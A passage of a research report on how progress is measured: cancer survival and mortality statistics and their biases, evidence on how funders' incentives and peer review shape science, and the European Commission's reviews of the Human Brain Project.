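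Publishing survival separately for each stage is a common way to correct for lead time, but stage migration can then raise the average for every stage without anyone living longer. Suppose doctors have classed three patients as early-stage, who will live for 9, 8 and 5 years, and two as late-stage, who will live for 3 years and 1 year. The averages are 7.3 years and 2 years. If a better scanner then reveals small deposits elsewhere in the body of the patient with 5 years left, the doctors move that patient to the late-stage group. The early-stage average rises to 8.5 years and the late-stage average to 3, though all five patients live exactly as long as before. Stage migration doesn't affect the average for all stages combined, which is 5.2 years both before and after.

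Overdiagnosis can change the combined figure a great deal. It means finding tumours that look like cancer under a microscope but would never have caused any harm. If doctors diagnose 1,000 people a year with a cancer and 40% survive, there are 400 survivors and 600 deaths. Now suppose a new test also finds 1,000 harmless tumours. There are 2,000 patients and 1,400 survivors, so survival has risen to 70%, and 600 people still die. (In a milder version, screening finds more of the slow-growing tumours because they spend longer in the body before causing symptoms. GAO called this length-time bias and used the term for harmless tumours as well.)

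There is good evidence that earlier detection can raise survival rates without reducing deaths. Trials of lung cancer screening in the 1970s and early 1980s compared screened people with a randomly chosen control group. The screened group had more cancers, at earlier stages, and its patients survived at much higher rates, but about as many people died in each group. Prostate cancer is another example. The number of new cases per 100,000 doubled between 1974 and 1990, from 65.6 to 131.8, as a blood test for the disease came into use. Deaths hardly changed, and Bailar and Gornik wrote that few informed observers thought the disease itself had become much more common.

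### The case for counting deaths

Bailar, the first director of the NCI's cancer control programme in the 1970s, became the best-known critic of its claims. In the 1986 article, he and Elaine Smith argued that the best single measure of progress was the age-adjusted mortality rate for all cancers combined. Death is the outcome people care about most, and changes in screening affect death certificates less than diagnoses. Combining all cancers also stops anyone from reporting only those where there has been progress.

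By that measure, the United States was losing ground against cancer. Cancer killed 278,562 Americans in 1962 and 433,795 in 1982, an increase of 56%. Much of the increase came from population growth, but the crude death rate rose by 25%, from 151.0 to 188.8 per 100,000. Most of that rise was due to ageing, and after adjusting for age, Bailar and Smith found a rise of 8.7%, from 170.2 to about 185. They called 35 years of work aimed mainly at better treatment "a qualified failure" and wanted to move money into prevention.

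Colleagues told Bailar and Smith to leave out lung cancer because smoking was driving it. Without lung cancer, the 8% rise in cancer mortality since 1950 became a 13% fall. Bailar and Smith replied that lung cancer was the clearest case of treatment failing. They added that anyone who excluded a cancer because its trend had little to do with treatment should also exclude cancers of the stomach and cervix, which had been declining for reasons other than treatment. Excluding all three, the mortality rate was 130.1 in 1950 and 128.9 in 1980, a fall of less than 1%.

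That seems fair as a test of treatment, but less so as a test of progress against cancer, which should also count deaths prevented by screening. Deaths from cervical cancer had fallen partly because doctors were screening for it, and researchers at the World Health Organization wrote to the journal that it was virtually the only common cancer in which medical action had substantially reduced deaths.

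### What is wrong with mortality

Several other letters to the journal that October described the weaknesses of mortality as a measure, mainly its delay. Vincent DeVita, the NCI's director, and David Korn, the chairman of its advisory board, pointed out that the expanded programme had begun only in 1972. They said that for many cancers, deaths in 1982 reflected diagnosis and treatment between 1972 and 1975, or even earlier. In support of their argument, the health department later told GAO that about 20% of the breast cancer patients who died in 1983 had been diagnosed more than ten years before.

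But a delay can explain the lack of a decline in mortality only for a limited time. In 1997, with 12 more years of data, Bailar and Gornik found that the mortality rate for 1994 was 2.7% higher than the rate for 1982, and they saw little reason to change the earlier conclusion. By then the treatments that DeVita and Korn had mentioned were about twenty years old.

Smoking is a bigger problem, because it can affect the death rate more than anything a research programme does, and its effect appears decades after people start or stop. World Health Organization researchers reported that in 28 developed countries, between 1960 and 1980, lung cancer deaths rose by 76% among men and the death rate for all cancers rose by 19%. Among women, lung cancer deaths rose by 135%, but from a much lower level, and the rate for all cancers fell by 2%. This difference is poor evidence that cancer research did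 more for women than for men.

A single national rate can also hide opposite trends. Deborah del Junco and John Annegers of the University of Texas compared 1950 with 1980, leaving out the same three cancers as Bailar and Smith. Mortality had fallen in age groups under 65 and risen in older ones. They doubted that treatment had been harming older patients. Other cancers caused by smoking might explain part of the rise, and doctors in 1950 may often have written "senility" on the death certificates of old people who had died of cancer. If so, some of the increase came from better record-keeping, and changes in diagnosis affect mortality rates too, although less than they affect survival rates.

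Even a correct cancer death rate doesn't show what caused it to rise or fall. Another correspondent, David Mann, noted that between 1964 and 1979 death rates fell by 26% for heart disease and 42% for stroke. He suggested that some of the people who survived as a result had lived long enough to die of cancer. Age adjustment should remove much of that effect, but perhaps not all.

### The auditors' study of 12 cancers

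Ted Weiss, who chaired a House subcommittee, asked GAO in April 1985 to find out whether the gains in survival were real or a statistical artifact. The auditors examined the period from 1950 to 1982 for the 12 cancers that were among the ten most common in either of those two years. This left out some cancers for which the NCI reported great progress, such as Hodgkin's disease and testicular cancer, and some with almost none, such as pancreatic cancer.

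For most of the cancers, GAO interviewed groups of surgeons, pathologists, epidemiologists and specialists in radiation and drug treatment at two leading cancer centres. It asked them whether the reported improvement was real and how patient care had changed since 1950. GAO then counted the improvement as real if at least two of three conditions were met: the gain in survival fitted the trends in new cases and deaths, doctors had adopted something that ought to help patients live longer, and the figures were free of obvious bias.

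By this rule, survival had really improved for 11 of the 12 cancers, but often by less than in the published figures. The table gives the rates for white patients for eight of these cancers.

| Cancer | Reported five-year survival, 1950 | Reported five-year survival, 1982 | GAO's view of the real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 43% | 71% | Moderate, and considerably less than reported |
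| Bladder | 53% | 77% | Moderate |
| Leukaemias | 10% | 33% | Dramatic for acute types, slight or none for chronic |
| Non-Hodgkin's lymphoma | 31% (1960) | 48% | Dramatic |
| Breast | 60% | 75% | Slight, and considerably less than reported |
| Colon | 41% | 53% | Slight |
| Lung | 6% | 12% | Slight for small-cell cancer, none for other types |
| Stomach | 12% | 16% | None |

Reported gains in survival were a poor guide to the size of the real ones. Prostate cancer had the largest reported gain of the 12 cancers, at 28 percentage points, but GAO thought that a large part of it, perhaps most, came from finding slow or harmless tumours. In 1950 many men saw a doctor only once they had symptoms, when the disease was usually advanced. By 1982 doctors often found small tumours during operations for something else. The reported gain for non-Hodgkin's lymphoma was only 17 points, but new drugs had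 turned an almost always fatal disease into one that doctors could often cure.

However, leukaemias and lymphomas made up less than a tenth of all cancers. GAO concluded that many more people were living longer than in 1950, but that they were a small share of all cancer patients.

The Department of Health and Human Services, the NCI's parent department, called the report "opinion, not fact". It objected that GAO had named several biases without estimating their size, so readers might imagine a large effect where there was hardly any. It thought the focus on survival was too narrow, given the advances in basic research and the fall in deaths among people under 65. It also feared that the gloomy tone would persuade doctors and patients that treatment made no difference.

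GAO replied that the opinions came from leading cancer specialists and that it had combined them with published data under a fixed rule. It had sent the draft to all 20 national comprehensive cancer centres. Most of the reviewers who had not taken part thought the tone was fair, and the few who disagreed were split over whether it was too negative or too positive. GAO said of the missing numbers that no single study could measure every bias for so many cancers.

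The department's best point was about numbers. GAO could say that the gain for breast cancer was considerably less than 15 points, but not whether it was 10 or 2, and a funder would act differently in the two cases. The rule also gave an odd result for stomach cancer. GAO found no bias that could have produced the rise from 12% to 16%, yet it concluded that nothing had improved, and the department complained that GAO had left the increase unexplained. But the department also wrote that the biases were "of almost academic interest", which is hard to accept because the lung screening trials had already shown survival rising with little change in deaths.

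DeVita called the report "offensive", according to Time, and Korn called it a "shabby polemic". Their department nevertheless accepted GAO's only recommendation and agreed that from 1987 the NCI would describe the possible biases whenever it published survival rates.

### Whether better survival goes with fewer deaths

A more direct way to check survival rates is to see whether the cancers with the biggest gains in survival also had the biggest falls in mortality. Welch, Schwartz and Woloshin (2000), in *Are Increasing 5-Year Survival Rates Evidence of Success Against Cancer?*, did this for the 20 most common solid tumours, using NCI data from 1950 to 1995. Survival rose for all 20, with gains ranging from 3 percentage points (pancreas) to 50 (prostate), while mortality fell for 12 and rose for 8.

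Across cancers, the change in survival had a correlation of 0.00 with the change in deaths and 0.49 with the change in the number of new cases. The second correlation is what one would expect if doctors were finding more early and harmless tumours. Welch and colleagues concluded that changes in survival over time mostly reflect changes in diagnosis.

The economist Frank Lichtenberg objected that they had not allowed for changes in incidence. If more people get a cancer while its treatment improves, deaths may stay level, and a simple correlation will not show the benefit of treatment. In a paper with the same main title, he held the growth in incidence constant and found a highly significant correlation between survival and mortality in American and Australian data. Maruvka, Tang and Michor, in *On the Validity of Using Increases in 5-Year Survival Rates*, defended the use of survival rates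 in a similar way, by comparing them with deaths divided by new cases.

The objection is right, so a correlation of zero does not show that treatment failed, but Lichtenberg's correlation doesn't show that treatment worked either. Take two cancers that each have 1,000 new cases a year, 40% survival and 600 deaths. Smoking doubles the true number of cases of the first, which now has 2,000 cases, 40% survival and 1,200 deaths. A new test finds an extra 1,000 harmless tumours a year of the second, which now has 2,000 cases, 70% survival and still 600 deaths. Reported incidence has doubled for both, and the cancer with better survival has fewer deaths. Anyone who held incidence constant would find survival and mortality closely linked, though treatment had not improved for either cancer. Dividing deaths by cases has the same flaw, since the ratio for the second cancer falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

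Survival rates are still useful in some settings. Welch and colleagues accepted them for comparing treatments within a randomised trial, because both groups are drawn from the same patients and their survival is measured from the same starting point. Outside trials, survival rates are most convincing for cancers that doctors still detect in much the same way as before. GAO found no bias in the figures for acute leukaemia, and experts could name the drugs responsible for the improvement. For childhood cancers, survival and mortality rates both show progress. Bailar and Gornik, who were sceptical of claims of progress, reported that death rates for each major type had halved since the 1970s, and they attributed the improved prognosis entirely to treatment.

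Survival is also useful to funders of treatment research because, unlike mortality, it covers only people who already have cancer, so an increase in smoking does not hide the effect of a better drug. Five-year results for patients treated this year will be available in five years. However, survival may rise fastest in the years when a new scan or blood test comes into use, which makes it hard to tell how much of the rise is due to treatment.

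### The committee on measures of progress

After the disputes of 1986 and 1987, the Senate Appropriations Committee asked the NCI to convene outside experts to settle how to measure progress. Lester Breslow of the University of California, Los Angeles, chaired the group, and Bailar was a member. The senators had wanted the group to include at least one member of the public, but everyone in it was a specialist in cancer or another health field. The group reported in 1988, and the NCI's journal published a summary, *Measurement of Progress Against Cancer*, in 1990.

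The Cancer Letter's *Progress Measures "Adequate," Committee Says* (1988) reported the main findings. The committee thought the existing measures were generally adequate if interpreted carefully. It called mortality the ultimate measure of the disease's impact on the population, and it warned that biases could produce trends in survival that reflected no real change. Its position on the central dispute was therefore closer to Bailar's than to the institute's, though its language was much milder than his.

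The committee also tried to deal with the delay. Besides incidence, survival and mortality, it wanted the NCI to track indirect measures that point to future changes, such as how many people smoke, how many women have smear tests and mammograms, and how many patients receive the best available treatment. A fall in smoking this year is fairly good evidence of fewer lung cancer deaths in twenty years. The committee included research findings too, but urged realism about them because discoveries had often failed to reach patients. An indirect measure deserves more weight when stronger evidence connects it to deaths. That evidence is very strong for smoking and much weaker for a promising laboratory result.

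The committee recommended that the NCI publish all of this together as a profile of progress at least every five years. An appendix suggested a new kind of death rate, which would divide deaths by the number of people diagnosed in a chosen starting year instead of by the whole population. This rate would show the effect of a new programme sooner, but it would have the same problem as survival rates, since more overdiagnosis in the starting year would lower it.

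### What the NCI reports now

Two regular publications now provide most of what the committee asked for. The *Annual Report to the Nation on the Status of Cancer*, which the NCI has produced with the American Cancer Society and other partners since 1998, covers the direct measures. The *Cancer Trends Progress Report*, an NCI website, adds many of the indirect ones. It covers prevention, screening, treatment and the end of life, and compares some of the figures with federal health targets. Itّ brings together data on smoking, mammography, new cases, survival and deaths. Neither publication combines its measures into a single score.

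The National Cancer Institute's *Annual Report to the Nation*, published in April 2025, found that cancer death rates declined steadily among both men and women from 2001 to 2022. Between 2018 and 2022 they fell by an average of 1.7% a year for men and 1.3% for women, according to the American Hospital Association's *Report finds steady decline in cancer death rates*. The rate of new cases among men fell until 2013 and then levelled off, while among women it rose slightly every year from 2003 to 2021 except 2020, when the pandemic kept many people away from their doctors.

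The American Cancer Society's yearly compilation, *Cancer Statistics, 2026*, has mortality data up to 2023. The death rate that year was 34% below its 1991 peak, according to Fox 13's *Cancer mortality rate in US hits new low*. The 2023 rate was therefore about 142 per 100,000, still well above 104, which is half the 1980 rate. The society estimates that the decline has averted 4.8 million deaths since 1991. This estimate compares actual deaths with the number expected if the rate had stayed at its peak, which smoking had helped to raise.

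Five-year relative survival reached 70% for people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021, and this was the main figure in the publicity. Rebecca Siegel, the compilation's lead author, told reporters that seven in ten people now survive their cancer for five years or more, up from half in the mid-1970s. She called it a "stunning victory" and credited mainly decades of research on treatment, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Fewer than seven in ten are actually alive after five years, because 70% is a relative rate. Mammography and the blood test for prostate cancer also spread during that half-century, so some of the 20-point gain must come from earlier diagnosis and the detection of harmless tumours.

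Survival rates for particular cancers and stages give better evidence that treatment has improved. Among people whose lung cancer had spread to distant parts of the body by diagnosis, five-year survival rose from 2% in the mid-1990s to 10%, according to the American Cancer Society (2026). Few of those tumours can have been harmless, so detecting harmless tumours is unlikely to explain the rise. Better scans may have moved some less serious cases into the group, but new drugs probably account for much of the change. Nine in ten of these patients still die within five years, and the NCI attributes the overall fall in cancer deaths largely to falling deaths from lung and other smoking-related cancers, which fewer people now get.

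## Studies of how funders' measures change research, 2003 to 2026

Nobody can know what the National Cancer Institute's scientists would have done if it had judged them differently, because there was no second institute to compare it with. Several groups of researchers have tried to get around this by comparing scientists, projects or countries under different rules, or by giving the same grant applications to many reviewers. Their evidence is better than the history of a single institution, though most of it concerns ordinary grants.

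### Paying universities for each paper

In the mid-1990s the Australian government began dividing some research money among universities by a formula that counted graduate students, research income and publications, regardless of the papers' quality. Butler (2003) reported in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* that the country's share of papers in the Science Citation Index, a large database of journals, had risen by 25% in a decade. But in a ranking of 11 developed countries by the citation impact of their papers, Australia had fallen from sixth in 1988 to tenth in 1993.

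Most of the growth was in minor journals. The number of Australian academic papers in the least prestigious quarter of journals doubled between 1995 and 2000, according to Lab Online's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can*. It rose by 50% in the next quarter of journals and by only 20% in the top half. Each paper earned its university between A$761 and A$1,061, and Butler noted that many universities passed the money on to the departments or even the individuals who had "earned" it. Splitting one paper into two could therefore bring more money to a scientist or their department.

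The dates don't fit well with reading this as a case of Goodhart's law, because Australia's fall in the citation ranking came before the formula had distributed any money. Lab Online's *The performance of Australian science*, on an earlier book by Butler, puts the fall in the second half of the 1980s and adds that citations then grew in line with publications. Butler blamed a wider "culture of evaluation" in universities, of which the formula was one part. That may be right, but it is hard to test because a culture has no starting date.

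The journal figures come from the right years, and they are better evidence that the formula changed what scientists did. They are weaker evidence of harm, because the number of papers in the better journals also increased. The formula did harm only if scientists would otherwise have used the time they spent on the extra minor papers for something more valuable.

Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017), in *Perverse effects of output based research funding*, repeated the analysis with longer time series and rejected Butler's conclusion. They could not find the decline in impact in current data, and had trouble finding it even in their reconstruction of her data. In their figures, both Australia's share of papers and the quality of its research rose after the government tied money to performance. Butler replied that they had misunderstood the Australian context. Diana Hicks, who studies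 research policy, pointed out that it is hard to say in which year such a policy takes effect, and a shift of two or three years can change whether the same curve supports Butler. Australia was also planning a national assessment of research quality by 2004 and first carried one out in 2010, so the later years of a long series no longer test what happens when a government pays for papers regardless of quality.

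The dispute spread to Norway, whose formula gives more points for papers in selected journals. Another group compared the two countries and concluded that the Norwegian formula worked better. Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2017), in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, answered that the group's own evidence contradicted this. In a separate comparison of countries, Sandström and van den Besselaar estimate that differences in total funding account for nearly 70% of the variation in highly cited output. If so, explaining a country's citation record by one formula is risky without first checking how much the country spent.

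Both sides agree that Australia published more. Whether the formula made its research worse is still unsettled.

### Longer terms and tolerance of failure

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American charity, appoints biomedical scientists and lets them choose what to work on. In the 1990s and 2000s each appointment lasted five years (now seven). HHMI was lenient at the first review, and a scientist who failed a review kept some funding for about two more years. The standard grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that includes the NCI, pays for a specified project for three to five years. A scientist whose project has gone badly will probably not get it renewed.

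Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, studied whether these rules change the science. They compared 73 scientists whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who depended on NIH grants and had won prestigious early-career prizes, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. They chose prizewinners because HHMI appoints people who are already outstanding, so typical NIH grantees would not have been a fair comparison.

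To make the groups more alike, they then estimated how likely HHMI was to appoint each person, based on field, age, papers, citations and earlier grants, and gave extra weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the appointees. Finally, they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, rather than its level. If one scientist had always published twice as many good papers as another, that constant difference would not affect the comparison.

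The HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They moved further from their earlier topics. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their own earlier papers.

Selection could still explain part of this. HHMI's reviewers could see things missing from a publication record, such as an unpublished result or an unusually good idea for the next five years. If they picked people who were about to do their best work, output would have jumped after 1995 even without the appointment, and weighting by past papers would not remove the effect. Azoulay and his co-authors thought the extra failures counted against this, because a committee that was only picking rising stars should not have got more flops. But the investigators had 35% more flops among 39% more papers, so the share of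 papers that flopped hardly changed. They had more hits per paper at about the same rate of failure, which fits both bolder research and good selection.

Another possibility is that scientists cite HHMI investigators more because of the prestige of the appointment. Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang later tested this on papers that investigators had published before they were appointed. Citations to those papers rose only slightly and briefly, so prestige probably explains little.

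The study also can't separate the effect of the long term from the effects of the salary, generous budget and freedom to change topics that HHMI investigators get. Any of these other benefits might matter more than the date of the next review. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, the economists Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham (2023) asked American academics how they would respond to hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths. Tenured professors said that a longer grant would make them take more risks, but the effects were small, and respondents would give up very little money for more time. People may be poor at predicting their own behaviour, but the survey is a reason to doubt that a funder could get HHMI's results just by reviewing its grantees less often.

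### Active management at ARPA-E

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), part of the US Department of Energy, supervises its projects much more closely. It funds risky work on energy technology. Each programme director oversees a set of projects and serves a three-year term that the agency can renew. By law, directors have the authority and the obligation to recommend that the head of the agency stop projects that fail to meet expectations, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017).

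Each ARPA-E project has a list of technical milestones. Every quarter the team sends in a report and meets the agency's staff, who then rate the whole project and each milestone by colour. ARPA-E (2024) told new teams that a green milestone is complete and meets all its requirements, that a yellow project is behind schedule, and that the agency's rating is not always identical to the team's own. An NCI grantee, by comparison, reports once a year, and the programme officer relies mainly on the grantee's account.

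The National Academies found that staff also change milestones, budgets and timelines while projects are running. This is sensible for risky research, since a milestone that was useful in the first month may be pointless by the twelfth. But it makes a project's record harder to interpret, because a team can finish with every milestone marked as met after its programme director has replaced the ones it was going to miss.

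*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) used the agency's internal data to study these decisions. It found that staff changed projects frequently, most often the timeline, and were more likely to cut time or money from a struggling project than to add it to a successful one.

Projects that staff had cut produced fewer short-term research outputs, even when Goldstein and Kearney compared them with projects that ended up about the same size. A project that shrank from $3 million to $2 million was less likely to produce anything than one that had $2 million all along. They take this as evidence that managers were cutting the right projects, and that a funder can accept more risk at the start if it is willing to cut later.

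That is plausible, but the cuts could also cause the difference. A team that loses a third of its budget may also lose its best engineer, or abandon an experiment that was nearly finished. The agency did not randomly exempt some struggling projects from cuts to see whether they would recover, so the data cannot show how many good ones it stopped. The staff who decide on the cuts also give the performance ratings. If a programme director loses faith in a project, its ratings and budget may fall together, regardless of how the research is going.

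In a companion paper, *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) studied how projects were selected. They found that programme directors favoured proposals on which outside reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. A funder that ranks proposals by average score would tend to reject those proposals. The two outside researchers had such detailed internal data partly because the study grew out of consulting work for the National Academies' assessment.

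Goldstein and colleagues provide some evidence on whether ARPA-E's style of management leads to useful technology. They followed 25 start-ups that the agency had funded in 2010. The companies patented more than comparable clean-energy start-ups, but were not clearly more successful as businesses. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, an ARPA-E spokesperson objected that the study had left out companies that grew from university research the agency had sponsored. The objection seems fair, and it would apply to any attempt to judge a research funder by a short list of its direct beneficiaries.

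### How far reviewers agree

Most public funders rely heavily on outside reviewers, although a programme director at ARPA-E can overrule them. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH's process and had 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 real applications. The reviewers showed no agreement on quality in either their scores or their written critiques. An application's assessment seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on its content.

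Part of the problem was that reviewers converted criticisms into scores differently. Each reviewer gave worse scores to applications in which they listed more weaknesses, but two reviewers who listed the same number of weaknesses could give quite different scores. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports that the team suggested a partial lottery, in which reviewers would remove the weak applications and the grants would be awarded at random among the rest.

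NIH reviewers meet to discuss applications after scoring them, and these discussions made the panels look more reliable than they were. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, because each panel had reached a consensus that other panels reviewing the same applications did not share.

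The main criticism of this work is that it used only applications the NIH had eventually funded, so all 25 came from roughly the top 18% of those it receives. Studies of this kind usually report inter-rater reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than between reviewers. If all the applications are about equally good, that share will be close to zero however careful the reviewers are. Low reliability in this sample would therefore not show that reviewers are unable to tell strong applications from weak ones.

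Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed this with 2,076 applications covering the NIH's whole range. The reliability of a single reviewer's score was 0.34. When they kept less than about the top 69% of applications, their estimate fell to exactly zero. So the result in Pier's experiment is what one would expect from a process that does distinguish good applications from bad ones.

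It is still bad news for a funder, because the NIH needs little help to reject the bottom half and the hard decisions are among applications like those 25. *When zero may not be zero* says that reviewers might make finer distinctions if funders asked them to compare only the best applications, but cites evidence that panels now mostly stick to the first scores. In another set of reviews, *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether a poor application deserved funding, and 33–35% of the time on the top-scoring ones. That gap exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a small difference of opinion is enough to split a pair over an application just above the cut-off.

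The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), examined 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders, using an analysis plan fixed in advance. Reviewers scored applications from 1 to 7, and their scores differed from the application's mean by 0.57 points on average. Because most applications scored near 5, a difference of half a point could move one a long way up or down the ranking. The reliability of a single reviewer's score was only 0.18 to 0.29.

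Averaging the scores of several independent reviewers makes them more reliable. If one reviewer has reliability *r*, a standard formula predicts that the average of *n* reviewers has reliability *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). For the NIH, three reviewers, each with reliability 0.34, give 1.02 / 1.68, or 0.61.

| Study | Applications | One reviewer | Average of several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pier and colleagues | 25, all eventually funded | 0.00 | 0.00 (three reviewers) |
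| Erosheva and colleagues | 2,076, whole range | 0.34 | 0.61 (three reviewers) |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | 24,690 in the main analysis, four funders | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.50 to 0.65 (about three to five reviewers) |

Researchers often treat 0.75 as good. The Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach it, which is not feasible for thousands of small grants.

In the Norwegian data, only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement came from stable habits of particular reviewers, so finding and retraining the reviewers who disagree most with others would achieve little. Using subject specialists may not help either, since they disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. More thorough reviews reduced disagreement by about 6%. The funders did not assign reviewers at random, so the specialists may have received the more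 contentious applications.

Unlike the other studies, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a large study of a European Union fellowship scheme, found very high agreement among reviewers of applications. This may not contradict the other findings. The applications were generally strong, and reviewers who score nearly everything highly will give similar scores even if they rank the applications differently.

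Scores seem to predict results poorly, so agreement between reviewers matters more than it otherwise would. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* found that scores only weakly predicted which funded grants would produce more. This comparison also covers only the top of the score range, because rejected applications have no papers from the grant to count.

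### What carries over to one very large programme

The findings on reviewers probably carry over best. Fourteen reviewers are too many for a small grant, but their fees would be trivial in a €1 billion programme. A funder could also give the same evidence to two panels that do not confer, and treat any disagreement between them as a warning. A single panel's unanimous report shows only that its members agreed by the end of the meeting. Higher stakes may not make reviewers more reliable. In Norway, reviewers disagreed no less about larger grants, though even the largest were far smaller than a flagship.

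The reliability figures from these experiments do not apply to a programme that is the only one of its kind. They measure how well reviewers rank many applications, and such a programme has no others to be ranked against. Its reviewers must decide whether it is good enough to continue, which none of the experiments tested.

The Australian evidence could apply inside a large programme that divides its money as Australia did. If a consortium of a hundred laboratories allocates next year's budget by the number of papers or datasets, each laboratory would have the same incentive that Australian universities gave their departments. The incentive is much weaker if the funder only reads the total in an annual report. The evidence is strong enough to expect laboratories to produce more of whatever the consortium counts, but not to predict that quality will fall.

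The HHMI and ARPA-E approaches both depend on funding many separate efforts. HHMI can tolerate a scientist's failure because dozens of others may succeed, and ARPA-E can stop a project without closing the agency. The funder of a single flagship programme lacks this protection. It can copy either approach only within the programme, by giving some teams long terms and stopping others, and it then needs a manager who can move money between teams and has no stake in the result. The NCI's virus programme lacked such a manager when contractors sat on the committee that renewed their contracts.

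How well ARPA-E's approach works also depends on the subject. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, a group that includes Goldstein and Kearney, think it suits research with a practical mission on early-stage technologies, when performance is still low but could soon improve quickly. A battery team can promise a certain amount of stored energy per kilogram by a certain month. Nobody knows what the equivalent quantity would be for a theory of the brain, and quarterly milestones might push teams towards whatever they can finish in a quarter.

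More reviewers and closer management would not protect a programme from a mistake that everyone in the field shares. Averaging removes errors that differ between reviewers, but if they all accept the same wrong assumption, adding more reviewers makes the panel more confident without correcting it. Even Zinder's committee, which criticised the virus programme, shared its belief in a viral cause. Hesselberg and colleagues note that very high agreement can be a sign that reviewers are too alike to catch what the others miss.

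## The European Commission's reviews of the Human Brain Project, 2013 to 2017

The Human Brain Project was a single consortium of more than a hundred institutions. The European Commission had panels of outside experts review it in 2015, 2016 and 2017, and a separate panel evaluated the flagship scheme as a whole. But the largest changes to the project came after hundreds of neuroscientists publicly protested against it in 2014.

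### How a review worked

The Commission could not commit ten years of money at once, so it used two kinds of contract. A framework partnership agreement set out the long-term plan and each side's responsibilities for the whole of Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020. Specific grant agreements, each lasting about two years, provided the money and listed the work. Both followed a "ramp-up phase" that ran from October 2013 to March 2016, for which the Commission paid €54 million under the previous research programme.

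During each grant, the consortium submitted deliverables and periodic reports. CORDIS, the EU's research database, publishes summaries of these reports, such as *Human Brain Project Specific Grant Agreement 1*, which covers April 2016 to March 2018. Outside experts read the reports and deliverables, questioned the scientists and wrote recommendations, and the Commission then decided what to do. Under the standard terms of EU research grants, it could accept or reject deliverables, let the work continue as planned, require changes to the plan, hold back payments, or move to end the grant. According to Nanowerk's *Human Brain Project receives 89 million euros from the European Commission*, the Commission was to release the money for the project's first two-year grant, signed in 2016, on the basis of periodic assessments of progress.

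In its 2014 paper on the flagships, the European Commission expected the project to monitor itself first, using milestones and key performance indicators that outsiders could verify. The Commission's experts would then examine the results. The experts therefore did not have to inspect a hundred laboratories, but they started from evidence the project had collected about itself. Future funding was to depend partly on performance, but the Commission did not specify a level of performance at which it would cut funding.

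The same paper lists the project's major milestones. The project would build six computing platforms, for sharing brain data, simulating brains, supercomputing, analysing patient records, running brain-like chips, and connecting brain models to virtual robots. It would open them to its own researchers by spring 2015 and to everyone by 2016, and they would be fully operational by 2018. A "high fidelity" model of the whole mouse brain would follow by 2021, and one of the human brain by 2023. The platform milestones were easy to check, but there was no agreed test for the later brain models, which were closer to the project's goal.

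### The open letter of July 2014

The first review was due in January 2015, fifteen months into the project. The project's leaders had to plan the next phase before then because the Commission wanted to sign the framework agreement by early 2015. In 2014 the executive board proposed cutting back experimental and cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain perceives, remembers and decides. Some of this work would move from the Commission-funded core project to partner projects, which would depend mostly on national governments for money.

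On 7 July 2014 a group of neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter asking for an independent panel to examine the project's science and management, and threatening to boycott the project without one. According to the World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015), the neuroscientists criticised its "narrow" approach and its "substantial failures" in openness and governance. The signatures grew from about 150 to more than 800. The signatories included Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel prize that autumn.

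The signatories had financial interests of their own. Many were eligible for money from the project, and *FET Flagships Interim Evaluation* (Carrozza, Brogren and colleagues, 2017) reports that neuroscientists widely believed it would use up all the public funding for their field in Europe. But the doubts about simulating a whole brain did not depend on who got the money, and according to Frégnac, most of the project's own members shared them.

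In September 2014, experts appointed by the Commission also recommended bringing neuroscience back into the project, according to Gènéthique's *Human Brain Project* (2014). The Commission's paper on the flagships, published the same month, called the process for selecting them a success and did not mention the letter.

That autumn the project's management set up a mediation panel of 27 experts, chaired by Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of the Jülich research centre in Germany. Jülich housed one of the project's supercomputers, so the critics had some reason to expect a mild report.

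### The first review and the mediation report

In January 2015, 19 experts spent three days in Brussels reviewing the project's first year. They called it "very challenging and ambitious" and expected its tools to change how neuroscientists work. Horizon 2020 Projects' *Commission introduces changes to HBP* quotes a blog post in which Thierry van der Pyl, a director at the Commission, set out three demands:

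- The project had to build its platforms with "a rigorous engineering approach" and attract many users, who would help to design and test them.
- It had to connect its experiments and data more closely with its modelling and simulation. Van der Pyl singled out cognitive research as fundamental, although the board had just tried to cut it.
- It needed a more efficient organisation, and it had to tell scientists and the public clearly what they could expect from it.

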